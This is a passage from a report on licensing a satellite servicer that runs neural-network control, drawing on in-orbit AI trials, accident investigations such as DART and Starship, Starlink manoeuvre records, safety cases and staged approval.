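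The fallback was also unusually simple. The cage could safely stop all control because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. A servicer near its client could not safely do the same.

### Docking inside the space station

The trial closest to the servicer's task took place inside the International Space Station. On 27 May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used a neural network to fly an Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across that moves using fans. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. The network controlled both position and orientation, using position data from the robot's standard navigation software.

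The robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way and moved half a metre. It then went to a point just short of its dock but failed to dock. When the position error exceeded a threshold, the onboard software switched to the robot's ordinary controller, which held it still. An operator started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the radio link dropped out.

The fallback worked in flight, which neither satellite trial showed. But Chapin and colleagues could not determine from their data why the first attempt failed. They suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The fallback, an ordinary controller, relies on that estimate too, so if they are right, it depended on the same estimate that had just caused the failure. A regulator would want the servicer to record enough data to determine the cause of such a failure.

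The simulation results had already shown that failures were likely. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, tested the network on large sets of randomised simulated moves and counted a success if the robot finished within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal. It succeeded about 92% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in eight manoeuvres is about 49%. Another network, trained without gradually increasing difficulty, succeeded less than 10% of the time.

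A failure rate of 8% was tolerable for a nine-kilogram cabin robot with a working fallback, but it would be far too high for a spacecraft whose failures could cause a collision. Astrobee also moves by pushing against air, whereas the servicer will use thrusters in a vacuum. Astrobee's software already knows the position of the fixture it docks with, but the servicer has to find its client with a camera.

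### Which trial was first

Several of these teams say they were first to do something, and their claims are easy to confuse. Infobae called AFRL's flight the first time AI had directly controlled an essential spacecraft function. Würzburg's network had done so nine months before AFRL's announcement, and AFRL doesn't claim to have been first.

Djebko and colleagues claim the first AI-based attitude controller to work in orbit. An earlier project on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite had a similar aim, but its team tested full control by the network only in simulation and on the ground. The claim by Djebko and colleagues holds for satellites. But Astrobee's network had controlled the robot's orientation five months earlier, so the claim holds for spacecraft in general only if a robot inside a space station doesn't count as one. Chapin and colleagues claim only the first control of a free-flying robot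 in space by reinforcement learning.

An applicant may cite any of these flights as precedent, so a licensing body should check what the software actually controlled.

### Software that proposes or only observes

In August, Shield AI (2026) announced a trial with the simulation company Sedaro on a NOVI Space satellite. Shield AI's Hivemind, an "AI pilot" that had previously flown aircraft, managed a group of one real satellite and five virtual ones. It balanced requests for images against battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health. Over 24 hours the real satellite carried out 189 of Hivemind's commands. Sedaro's software, which uses onboard simulation to check decisions before the satellite acts on them, approved each command.

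The arrangement resembles the military standard's third control category, in which software can only propose a hazardous action. It would be an attractive design for the servicer if the checking software were simple enough to verify. The 189 approvals are hard to interpret, though, because Shield AI doesn't state how many commands Sedaro's software rejected. If it rejected none, the trial provides little evidence of whether it would catch a bad command, and if it rejected hundreds, Hivemind needed a lot of correction. Shield AI also doesn't identify in the announcement which parts of Hivemind are learned, so a regulator would have to ask the company before using it as evidence about neural networks.

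Some AI in orbit has no control over its spacecraft. In April 2026 the Earth-observation satellite Yam-9 ran Gemma 3, a Google model that interprets text and images. Begeek's *Yam-9 prouve que l’IA peut fonctionner directement dans l’espace* reports that researchers asked the model to find features such as infrastructure around railway junctions, and that it identified them on board. A wrong answer might waste time on the radio link, but it wouldn't move the satellite. The flight shows that a large model can run on a satellite's computer, but it provides little evidence about whether such a model could steer a satellite safely.

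### Shadow mode

AFRL let its network steer and kept the guards in shadow mode. An operator can instead let the ordinary system steer while the network only records what it would have done. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, did this on a CubeSat called LIME. Their network received live data and chose between drifting, turning the solar panels to the Sun and slowing the reaction wheels, but the satellite did not carry out its choices.

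After launch, they found that the data columns were in the wrong places, so the network was reading other data as wheel speeds. Some measurements were also in different units from those in the simulator. Neither mistake could harm the satellite because the network did not control it, but if it had, it would have acted on incorrect inputs.

The trial also shows that a shadow record needs to contain the network's inputs as well as its choices. To save radio capacity, the team at first sent down only the choices, and then struggled to match them with the inputs. In ground checks, the network had mostly chosen to drift whatever its inputs were, so a log of its choices would look much the same whether the columns were right or wrong. For the servicer, the company should keep the images, the estimates, the commands and the time of each.

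Whitney and Melville have carried out the first four steps of a six-step sequence: simulation, a study of how the network responds to chosen inputs, tests on a ground copy of the satellite, and shadow running. In the fifth step, a person would approve each of the network's recommendations. In the sixth, the network would act alone on types of action that people have approved in advance.

Shadow mode would suit the servicer's position estimator better than its guidance controller. If ground controllers fly the servicer to a holding point 50 metres from the client, the company can check every estimate against the laser rangefinder's readings, even though the estimates aren't used to steer. The guidance controller's choices are harder to judge because the servicer doesn't carry them out. If the controller selects a push to the left and the servicer goes straight on, the next image shows the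 result of going straight on. The company never sees where a series of the controller's decisions would have led. Testing with recorded data has the same weakness.

A safety filter in shadow mode has a similar problem. The first command it would have changed is informative, but once the spacecraft carries out that command unaltered, the rest of the flight is no longer what it would have been with the filter active.

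### Approaching in stages

The networks eventually have to take control. The company can limit the risk by starting where a mistake is harmless and moving closer only when the results justify it.

| Stage | What steers the servicer | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to an empty point far from the client | The learned controller, using simulated positions | Whether the real thrusters and delays match the simulator |
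| Approach to 50 metres on passively safe paths | Ground controllers, with both networks in shadow mode | The estimator's errors in real sunlight |
| Approach to 30 metres and retreat, several times | Both networks, with the filter and backup active | How the networks behave together, and how often the filter intervenes |
| Final approach | Both networks, with the filter and backup active | Whether the estimator stays accurate at close range |

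The first stage uses Shield AI's idea of virtual satellites. The servicer has nothing to hit at the empty point, so the company could switch off a thruster to see how the controller responds. In the second stage, the servicer could hold its position for a whole orbit and photograph the client as the angle of the sunlight changes.

Success at one distance is a reason to try the next, but doesn't prove the next is safe. The company's first safety claim allows only a twenty-fifth as much error at 2 metres as at 50. The camera images also change, perhaps from showing the whole client at 50 metres to showing part of one panel at 2 metres. The dangerous last stretch is also the hardest to test in shadow mode, because the company would need another controller that it trusted to fly there.

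Even a large flight campaign has too few trials to measure rare failures. Twenty approaches without a collision would put the 95% upper bound on the collision risk at about 14%, while the company claims 0.1%. Supporting that claim would take about 3,000 collision-free approaches, and nobody will fly that many before the first commercial one. But a small number of flights can show whether the simulator used for the 3,000 simulated approaches is accurate.

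To do this, the company should make its prediction before it flies. It could simulate approaches from every plausible starting position and publish a range that includes 90% of the simulated results for, say, the greatest sideways error. About two of 20 real approaches should then fall outside the range. If seven did, the simulator would almost certainly be wrong, because with a correct simulator, seven or more would fall outside in only about one in 400 sets of 20 approaches. The company would then have to correct the simulator and repeat the simulated approaches, even if all 20 flights had ended safely.

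## Operating records and accident reports

A company might fly 20 approaches in a trial campaign. Some autonomous space systems have been in service for years, so their records cover far more events, including a few accidents. These records show which problems preflight tests missed and how much anyone can learn from an operating record. But regulators can't use them to judge how reliable a neural network is, because most of these systems follow rules that people wrote.

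### Rockets that destroy themselves

An autonomous flight safety system destroys a rocket that strays off course. It isn't a learned component. *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* (Parker, 2019) describes NASA's version as a box on the rocket that compares readings from satellite navigation and inertial sensors with rules that engineers load before launch. If the rocket breaks a rule, the box ends the flight. People still decide whether to launch.

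The system can mistakenly let an errant rocket fly on or destroy a healthy one. Parker estimates that removing the human officer saves three to five seconds, which lets engineers widen the boundaries the rocket must stay within. Robert Cabana, then director of NASA's Kennedy Space Center, argued in Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* that an officer may destroy a rocket near the edge of its corridor when its guidance is already steering it back. A computer, he said, can update fast enough to detect the correction.

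Engineers tested these systems for years before relying on them. NASA wrote the original core software, and the US Air Force rewrote it to the standard for safety-critical use. Test versions flew on aircraft and rockets from 2005. On SpaceX's Falcon 9, the system flew in shadow mode on several launches before it became the primary means of destroying the rocket, if needed, on 19 February 2017. A range safety engineer quoted in Vandenberg Space Force Base's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system’s integration* says SpaceX flew various versions to refine the design, so the earlier flights did not all test the final version.

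NASA's own unit made eight shadow flights before its first operational flight, which was on Rocket Lab's Electron rocket in December 2019. Rocket Lab reported four shadow flights on Electron in a press release carried by SpaceNews, and Parker's list of test flights also includes suborbital rockets.

Eight clean flights support only a claim that the failure rate is below 31%, while the system has to be 99.9% reliable. Most of the evidence for 99.9% reliability had to come from hardware qualification and software certification. The shadow flights could show that the sensors worked on a real rocket and that the software didn't order the destruction of a healthy one, but not much about whether the system would fail to destroy a rocket that went off course, because it doesn't need to act when a rocket stays on course. Engineers have to test for that failure on the ground by simulating rockets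 that go wrong in many different ways.

Certification took a long time even though people could read the rules. NASA began developing a common version of the software for all American launch sites in 2020. That year, the director of NASA's Wallops launch site told SpaceNews that reviewers had found errors in the software. After rehearsals of the official tests in December 2021, NASA said it was more than 99% confident that the tests would succeed, and expected certification by the end of February 2022. According to NASA, the software was fully certified on 3 March 2023, a year later than planned. An applicant who proposes a neural network for a comparable safety role shouldn't expect a quicker review.

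### Starship's late break-up

On 20 April 2023 SpaceX's Starship rocket left its planned path during a test flight, and its autonomous flight safety system issued a destruct command. The rocket broke up only after what the FAA (2023) called an "unexpected delay". Fortune (2023) reported that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the delay at nearly a minute. Aerospace America quoted a SpaceX statement that all the detonators had fired as expected, but found no official public account at the time of how the system should have worked or what went wrong.

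If SpaceX's statement is right, the software made the correct decision and the problem came after the detonators fired. Shadow flights couldn't have exposed such a problem, because a system in shadow mode doesn't control the explosives. Engineers would have had to test or analyse how quickly the charges break up that particular rocket in flight. A safety claim about the system should therefore specify the outcome and a time limit, for example that the rocket breaks up within a stated number of seconds.

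The servicer's backup needs a time limit for the same reason. If the thrusters responded a minute later than expected, a servicer moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel another six metres.

SpaceX carried out the investigation itself, under FAA oversight. Its report listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system and tighter control of design changes. The FAA accepted the report and closed the investigation in September 2023, but this didn't clear SpaceX to fly again. The licence had covered only one launch, so SpaceX had to apply for a modification, and the FAA required evidence that it had carried out the corrective actions directly tied to public safety. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX said it had made the flight safety system more reliable.

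This is a useful model for learned software because the licensing body can make the next flight depend on evidence about the last one. Its weakness is that the FAA relies heavily on companies to investigate themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not evaluated how well this works. Most of the people GAO consulted supported the process, but some doubted that operators could credibly investigate their own mishaps.

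GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023) counts 50 mishaps in 433 commercial launches between 2000 and January 2023, none of which killed or seriously injured a member of the public. But if those launches were independent trials with equal risk, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a public casualty would be about 0.7% per launch. The FAA's limit of 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches is about 70 times stricter, so 23 years of launches across the industry can't directly confirm that launches meet the limit.

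### What Starlink's manoeuvre counts measure

SpaceX's Starlink satellites avoid collisions automatically, far more often than any other system in this report. Every six months, SpaceX reports on them to the FCC, which wrote the company's voluntary reporting commitments into its licences. The latest report (SpaceX, 2026) covers December 2025 to May 2026. SpaceX doesn't state in it whether any part of the collision-avoidance system is learned, so a regulator shouldn't cite it as evidence about either learned or conventional software.

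A Starlink satellite manoeuvres when its estimated chance of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard that SpaceX gives as 1 in 10,000. SpaceX also uses criteria based on how closely the two objects will pass. The first two counts below come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and the third from Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

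| Six months to the end of | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

A stricter threshold produces more manoeuvres in the same traffic, and SpaceX describes its present threshold as even more conservative than before. A higher manoeuvre count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that orbit has become more dangerous.

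The FCC also asks how many close approaches SpaceX identified. The report gives the number of manoeuvres instead, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the system took no action on a close approach. The report mentions no collisions, but their absence would be weak evidence about the system even if the FCC had all the missing numbers.

Suppose each of the 207,152 manoeuvres responded to a collision risk of 3 in 10 million. If the satellites had ignored every warning, the expected number of collisions would have been only 0.06, with a 94% chance of none. A useless system would probably have had the same clean record. If the average risk was 1 in 100,000, a useless system would have had only a 13% chance of avoiding a collision, and the clean record would be stronger evidence that the system works. The report doesn't give the risk behind each manoeuvre, so a regulator can't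 tell which case is closer to the truth.

Other operators also prevent some collisions. When another satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX often agrees that the other operator will move first and that Starlink will act later if the risk remains. SpaceX acknowledges that this makes it hard to count how often other satellites moved.

The report is most informative about failures. SpaceX recorded 22 events in which a satellite didn't reduce the collision risk as intended. In 19 of these, predictions of the other object's path were late, inconsistent or inaccurate, and five of those 19 involved the same poorly tracked object. In the remaining three events, an outage at Space-Track.org, the American government's website for tracking data, delayed the warning. Operating records are good at exposing interactions that engineers testing a single satellite would struggle to discover. For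 example, newly launched payloads can enter Starlink's orbits before anyone has tracked them properly.

Dividing 22 by the number of manoeuvres gives about 1 in 9,400, which is not the system's error rate. SpaceX can count the cases in which it recognised a risk and failed to reduce it, but it may have no record of cases in which the software wrongly calculated that an approach was harmless, because no manoeuvre followed.

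To look for such errors, SpaceX could compare its predictions with later tracking data for a random sample of close approaches, including those that led to no manoeuvre. If the predictions are sound, an object should end up inside its predicted 90% region about nine times in ten. SpaceX complains in the report that some other operators publish unrealistic estimates of their uncertainty. It encourages regulators to check the quality of those operators' predictions, and the FCC could apply the same check to Starlink.

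### How DART hit its target

NASA's DART spacecraft (not the later asteroid impact mission of the same name) is the closest precedent for an accident involving the servicer. In April 2005, DART was supposed to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without human help. It followed a programmed sequence, had no learned components and couldn't receive commands from the ground. About 11 hours into the mission, it ran into MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the navigation software calculated at that moment that DART was 130 metres away and retreating.

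The software kept a running estimate of DART's position and speed and corrected it with sensor measurements. The accident began when the estimate and the measurements differed too much, so the software discarded its estimate and started again from the satellite navigation receiver's readings. But the receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, enough to add 108 metres of position error in three minutes if uncorrected.

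Later measurements should have corrected the estimate, but shortly before launch engineers had lowered the gain, a setting that controls how much weight the software gives to measurements. The estimate therefore kept drifting until the software reset it again, which happened about every three minutes for the rest of the mission. These wrong estimates made DART waste fuel on unnecessary corrections.

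DART also carried a video sensor that could measure the distance to MUBLCOM accurately. The software was programmed to start using those measurements once DART passed through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres. It could still steer towards MUBLCOM using the direction from the sensor, but it had no accurate measure of the distance. The collision avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data as the guidance system and couldn't prevent the collision.

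The table matches each link in this chain to evidence that could have exposed it before launch. NASA's investigators identified several of these gaps.

| Link in the chain | Evidence that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| The receiver misreported speed, but its simulated version was perfect | A comparison of the simulated receiver with the real one |
| Few people on the team knew that the software used this speed after a reset | Development records that traced the change to everyone it affected |
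| The requirements allowed an error of 2 metres per second, but the software couldn't cope with 0.6 | Fault injection up to the permitted limit |
| Engineers lowered the gain late and didn't test it properly | A repeat of the tests on flight hardware and software |
| The sphere was too small for the actual navigation errors | Randomised simulations with realistic errors, and a design review |
| Collision avoidance relied on the guidance system's data | A fault tree that included shared causes |
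| Failure analysis covered dead components but not inaccurate ones | Analysis and tests of degraded sensors |

More simulations of the same kind would have added little, because every run would have assumed a perfect receiver. A mathematical proof that assumed this would have had the same flaw. NASA's investigators recommended that engineers verify and validate simulations as rigorously as flight software. They also recommended that collision avoidance on such spacecraft use sensors completely independent of the main navigation sensors. This recommendation supports giving the servicer's backup its own laser rangefinder.

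NASA's oversight team might have noticed some of these problems, but project managers had ruled that its remit did not include examining raw test data or independently testing some components. A licensing body that sees only an applicant's summaries could miss problems for similar reasons.

The investigators had no wreckage, so they worked from telemetry, hardware tests and simulations. They found the misuse of the speed reading by examining the code. If the software had used a learned component, they would have needed the exact network and the inputs it received.

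#### A lander that ignored a correct reading

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, part of its Hakuto-R programme, in April 2023 after another conflict between an estimate and a measurement. As the lander passed over the rim of a crater, its measured altitude jumped by about three kilometres. The reading was correct, but the navigation software treated it as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. The software later estimated the lander's altitude as zero when the lander was still about five kilometres above the surface. The lander continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

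The accident didn't involve a learned component either. The software had a sensible rule for rejecting bad data, but the rule relied on the estimate being roughly right. ispace had changed the landing site after a major design review, and it found that its simulations hadn't adequately represented the terrain on the new route. This is a reason to repeat the servicer's tests when the client or the approach path changes, even if the software stays the same. The accident also supports triggering the backup when the rangefinder and the position estimator disagree, because software that chooses between them may discard the correct reading.

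### Making learned systems comparable

Nobody knew at the time that DART had hit MUBLCOM. An operator can't report a near miss that it hasn't noticed, and one that has to judge what counts as a near miss has an incentive to be generous to itself. The licensing body should therefore set numerical triggers that the servicer's computer can check automatically, using sensors that the networks don't use. Reasonable triggers for the servicer would be:

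- the rangefinder and the position estimator disagree by more than 5% of the distance;
- the measured closing speed exceeds 10 centimetres per second;
- the safety filter changes a command by more than a stated amount;
- the backup fires, or a person aborts the approach.

A regulator can learn more from near misses than from a count of collisions because near misses are more common. If the company completes 40 approaches without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision risk per approach is still about 7%. But if the estimator's error exceeded 5% even once, and the company has ruled out a rangefinder error, the company's first safety claim is false.

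The company must also report every approach it starts, including those it aborts, with the distance covered and the lighting. Four near misses in 10 approaches are much worse than four in 400. Each record must include the hashes of the networks and the other safety software. If the company retrained the estimator after 30 of its 40 approaches, only the last 10 are direct evidence about the new version, and the upper bound for that version is about 26%. SpaceX doesn't break down Starlink's counts by software version, although it mentions releasing software updates in response to a suspected hardware failure.

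#### What the servicer should record

Parker notes that an autonomous flight safety system makes the radio link to the ground less critical. With the older system, an officer needed the data during the flight to decide whether to destroy the rocket. Now people use the data to follow the flight and to investigate afterwards. An operator could therefore be tempted to save money on the link, since the rocket can fly safely without it. If the system is a black box, those data may be the only way to find out why something went wrong, so the licence should explicitly require them.

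The amount of data is manageable. If the 10,000 images from an approach take one megabyte each, they total 10 gigabytes, which would take about 11 hours to send at two megabits per second. The servicer could store the images and send them after the approach. But a collision might destroy the storage, so the servicer should also send a short record of each cycle as it happens. This record would contain the estimated position, the rangefinder reading, the network's command, the command after filtering and the time of each. At 100 bytes per cycle and ten cycles per second, sending it would need only eight kilobits per second. The servicer could add a few compressed images whenever a trigger fires.

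Investigators could then replay the inputs through an exact copy of the networks. If the copy produces the same commands, they can change one input at a time to look for the cause. If it doesn't, they should suspect timing, radiation or a different software version.

#### Sharing the results

One company's flights will rarely produce enough data, so regulators would benefit from pooling records from several. In 2010 the FAA tried to set up a voluntary system for sharing lessons from mishaps, but companies chose not to take part, according to *GAO Wants FAA To Improve How It Investigates Space Launch Mishaps*. By 2023 there was still no formal mechanism. SpaceX argues in its Starlink report that the FCC should require all operators to disclose the same information, partly because nobody can compare SpaceX's figures with other operators'. SpaceX has a commercial interest in imposing this duty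 on its competitors, but the argument is sound. Licence conditions with common definitions of a near miss and an approach would be more likely to work than another voluntary scheme.

Companies may object to revealing their designs, and export controls can prevent publication even when companies agree to it. The DART project team shared too little technical information with a foreign supplier because of perceived export restrictions. NASA later withheld the full accident report because it contained export-controlled information, but its ten-page public overview explains the main causes clearly enough for other engineers to check their own designs. A regulator could publish similar overviews and keep the images, weights and detailed logs confidential.

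## Combining the evidence into a licensing decision

The company's application now contains image counts, test results, a proof about single control steps, a fault tree and a plan for flight trials. None of these alone shows that the servicer is safe enough to approach its client. The licensing body needs to know which claim each piece supports and what happens if that piece is wrong. Engineers usually set this out in a safety case, a structured argument that British launch operators already have to submit.

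### The parts of a safety case

Suppose the company wants to show that its backup works. That part of the safety case could contain:

- a claim: if the networks steer towards the client, the backup stops the servicer before contact;
- evidence: 299 simulated approaches in which testers made the networks misbehave and the backup stopped the servicer every time;
- an argument that connects the two: the misbehaviour in the tests resembles what could happen in orbit;
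- an assumption: the client isn't tumbling;
- a defeater, which is a stated reason to doubt the case: the testers never caused a failure within the last 10 metres.

The company can answer the defeater by repeating the tests at closer range. If the backup then fails, the company has to change the servicer or narrow the claim. The company can also leave the defeater unresolved and ask the licensing body to accept it, for example because a touch at 1 centimetre per second couldn't break anything off.

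A full safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is too broad to test, so engineers split it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. A split is sound only if the narrower claims cover every possibility.

### A safety case for an AI monitor

*Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) presents an example from MDA Space, which builds space robots, and its partner Critical Systems Labs. Their AI looks for anomalies in telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground. It works alongside rule-based checks and human reviewers, and people still decide what the robot does, so the AI has much less control than the servicer's networks.

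The top claim has two branches, that the AI's actions stay within bounds and that adding the AI reduces the overall risk. The argument then considers three cases: the telemetry contains no anomaly, it contains one that the AI detects, or it contains one that the AI misses. These cases cover every possibility, and the engineers must explain what protects the robot when the AI is wrong.

Missed anomalies matter because people may check less carefully once an AI is helping. Suppose reviewers working alone catch 80% of anomalies and an AI independently catches 70%. Together they catch 94%. But if the reviewers relax and catch only 30%, the combined figure falls to 79%, slightly less than the reviewers caught alone. Gasperski and colleagues record such doubts as defeaters. In a sample from the human-factors part of their case, they mark one defeater as undeveloped because they haven't finished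 the rebuttal. A regulator can learn more from that label than from an argument with no visible gaps.

Their early test results also show why a safety case shouldn't rely on a single score. They used combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few conditions at a time. In the largest set, of 3,970 tests, the better models passed 96.6% on average but recognised only half of the cases with no anomaly. Those cases made up less than 1% of the tests, so they barely affected the overall score and were too few to measure the false alarm rate.

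Gasperski and colleagues also tried metamorphic testing, in which engineers change an input in a known way and check that the output changes as it should. For example, if the AI correctly finds nothing wrong, shifting the data by a second shouldn't produce an alarm. The best models failed 30 of 150 tests of that rule. A licensing body could use the same method with little effort on the servicer's position estimator. After an image is rotated by 10 degrees about its centre, the estimator should report the same distance and an orientation that differs by 10 degrees.

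### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to explain away contrary evidence. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis.

The usual example of a flawed safety case is the one for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared it had missed the fire hazard. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years. An operator with 40 uneventful approaches could easily make the same mistake.

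Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly in response to such criticism. It requires engineers to search for defeaters and record them in the safety case. They must then refute each one, change the system or the claim to address it, or justify accepting the remaining doubt. The case is complete when nobody can think of a credible doubt that would change the decision.

Assurance 2.0 also calls for assessing how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose the company reports 1,000 clean approaches in perfect lighting. A servicer that fails only in long shadows would produce the same record, so those runs can't show whether this one has that fault. Fifty approaches in long shadows would be far more informative.

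This answers much of Leveson's objection, but the company still chooses which doubts to write down, and it has an interest in choosing ones it can answer. The licensing body should therefore add defeaters of its own. It could also hire a separate team, whose reputation would depend on finding problems, to argue in writing that the servicer will hit its client, and require the company to respond.

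### The servicer's case

The table lists the company's three claims and the strongest defeater for each. It also separates what the licensing body's staff could check from what probably needs an independent assessor, a specialist who had no part in the design.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Strongest defeater | What the regulator can check itself | What needs an independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
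| 1. The estimator is never wrong by more than 5% of the distance | Data records, held-out tests, laboratory images, comparison with the rangefinder in orbit | No finite test supports "never", and nobody can define every valid image | Image counts by condition, the log of test-set use, file hashes | Tests on images the company has never seen; whether rendered images match the real camera |
| 2. While claim 1 holds, the controller never commands a closing speed above 10 centimetres per second | A proof covering every single control step | Orbital motion or a stuck thruster can raise the speed without a command | Units, input ranges, regions marked "unknown" | A second proof with a different verifier; the equations of motion |
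| 3. The chance of a collision is below 1 in 1,000 per approach, faults included | Random simulations, fault injection, tests of the filter and backup, flight trials | One cause could defeat the networks and the backup together | The number of runs, the rule for failures, shared parts in the fault tree | The realism of the simulator; hardware tests of the backup |

The company can't answer the defeater to its first claim, so it should withdraw the word "never". It might be able to support the claim that the estimator's error rarely exceeds 5%, and that when it does, the comparison with the rangefinder triggers the backup in time.

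The second claim is still valid, but it applies only while the estimator is accurate, so it offers no protection in the situation that worries the licensing body most. The decision therefore depends mainly on the third claim, which the company must be able to support without assuming that the networks always work.

### If the backup uses the camera's estimate

The company can support the third claim by combining two weaker ones. Suppose the networks alone would cause a collision in fewer than 1 in 50 approaches, and the backup fails to prevent a collision less than 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the risk of a collision is below 1 in 5,000 per approach.

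Splitting the claim saves testing. The company needs 149 clean approaches with the backup switched off to support the first figure at 95% confidence, and 299 successful rescues to support the second. It can then be at least 90% confident that both are right. Demonstrating 1 in 5,000 directly would take about 15,000 clean approaches at 95% confidence. The second figure applies only if the rescues are tested in situations like the dangerous ones the networks create.

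Suppose the company leaves out the rangefinder to save money, so the backup takes its distance from the learned estimator. If half of the dangerous approaches begin with a wrong estimate, the backup will miss the danger in that half. The collision risk could then be about 1 in 100, ten times the claimed limit. The first two claims are no weaker than before, because neither involves the backup. The third is no longer supported, even though every test result in the application is still correct.

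Making the estimator meet its 5% limit wouldn't fully restore the argument, because an error that drifts within that limit can hide a real closing speed of 10 centimetres per second. A separate rangefinder restores most of it, but the company still has to look for other shared causes. If 1 dangerous approach in 20 came from a fault that also disabled the backup, such as a failed power supply, those cases alone would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000.

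A licensing body could reasonably refuse the version without the rangefinder. More simulation would not resolve the defeater if the simulator gave the networks and the backup the same flawed estimate, and the company has an obvious way to fix the design.

### Decisions between yes and no

With the rangefinder, the evidence might justify a cautious first approach but not 50 unsupervised ones. The licensing body can permit the first and set conditions for going further.

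*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025), by engineers from MDA Space, NASA and other organisations, proposes a sequence of this kind for robots on the Moon. After ground testing, people operate the robot remotely while its autonomous software observes and advises. The software then controls simple tasks, and later combinations of tasks, while people approve its plans. In the last phase, the software works alone. Each phase ends when the robot meets success criteria that everyone agreed in advance.

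The paper draws on Orbital Express, an American mission in 2007 in which one satellite refuelled another and replaced its battery. At first the servicing satellite stopped after every scripted command and waited for permission from the ground. The operators gradually removed these stops, and in the final scenario the satellite separated, flew around the other satellite, captured it and serviced it without waiting for permission. The operators compared its telemetry with simulations throughout, which was important because there were too few trials to show a low failure rate.

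#### Hold points and human approval

For the servicer, the licence could require a stop at each of the following distances.

| Hold point | What the data must show before the servicer continues |
|---|---|
| 50 metres | The file hashes match the licence, and the estimator, running in shadow mode, stays within 2.5 metres of the rangefinder for a whole orbit |
| 30 metres | The two agree within 1.5 metres, and a test firing of the backup succeeds |
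| 10 metres | The two agree within half a metre, the filter has made no large corrections, and the sunlight will stay within the operating domain until contact |

A controller on the ground would give the go-ahead at each stop. The controller can judge evidence that changes slowly, such as a trend in the estimator's error, but can't be the final safeguard. If the controller needs 30 seconds to understand a warning and respond, the servicer travels three metres in that time.

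Frequent approvals can also make people less attentive. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* reports this concern from the International Space Station, where operators of a robotics program have to authorise one step after another. Three stops with different checks are probably better than 30 identical ones. The company should test its controllers in rehearsals by inserting bad data and counting how often they approve it. If they approve 5 of 20 unsafe approaches, the safety case shouldn't give much credit for human approval.

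#### The operating domain

The licence should restrict the servicer to conditions that the evidence covers, and the flight computer should enforce the restriction where possible. A rule against direct sunlight in the camera is easy to enforce because engineers can calculate the Sun's position. It is harder to enforce a rule that the client satellite must look like the images in the training set, so the licence would do better to name the client satellite.

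A regulator can also restrict learned software according to how severe its failures could be. According to the lunar paper, aviation regulators in Europe initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only where a failure couldn't be catastrophic or hazardous, and their guidance doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. A space regulator that copied this policy would exclude the guidance controller unless the backup lowered its criticality. The rule is simple to apply, but it would stop operators from collecting the flight evidence that might justify changing it.

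#### Trials and expiry

The lunar paper suggests choosing the number of trials from a target, such as 99.7% success, and a confidence level, such as 95%. With those figures, the 3/*n* calculation gives about 1,000 trials without a failure. The paper instead recommends a sample-size formula for small populations, which suits a survey of a fixed group, such as 80 of a village's 100 households. The servicer's future approaches are not a fixed group, so the formula could make a short test campaign look more conclusive than it is. The paper also leaves the target to "stakeholders". For the servicer, the licensing body should set it, because owners of nearby satellites would share the risk but have no part in negotiating the target.

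An expiring licence limits the harm if everyone has been too optimistic. Suppose the company claims a collision risk of 1 in 1,000 per approach and the true figure is 1 in 100. The chance of at least one collision would be 39% under a licence for 50 approaches and about 5% under a licence for five. It therefore makes sense for the first licence to expire after a small number of approaches, even if it also has an end date.

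Required reports help the licensing body decide whether to renew a licence. The licence should state in advance what will happen after each type of reported event. For example, a disagreement between the rangefinder and the estimator could stop further approaches until the company explains it, and a backup firing could stop them until the licensing body agrees to a restart. Otherwise the company and the licensing body will have to argue about how serious an event is while a customer waits for its fuel.

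### Retraining as a licence change

If the licence lists the hashes of the approved files, it automatically excludes a retrained network. But requiring a full licence application for every new version would waste time and could make the servicer less safe, because a company that has found a weakness in how its network handles backlit images might keep flying that version to avoid months of review.

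The licence can instead match the review to the change.

| Change | What the company repeats | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Reloading the approved file after a radiation error | The hash check | None |
| Retraining the estimator for the same client | All image tests, the simulated approaches, and shadow running at 50 metres | Short, under a plan agreed in the original licence |
| Retraining the controller | The proof, the simulated approaches and the staged flight trial | Short, under the same plan |
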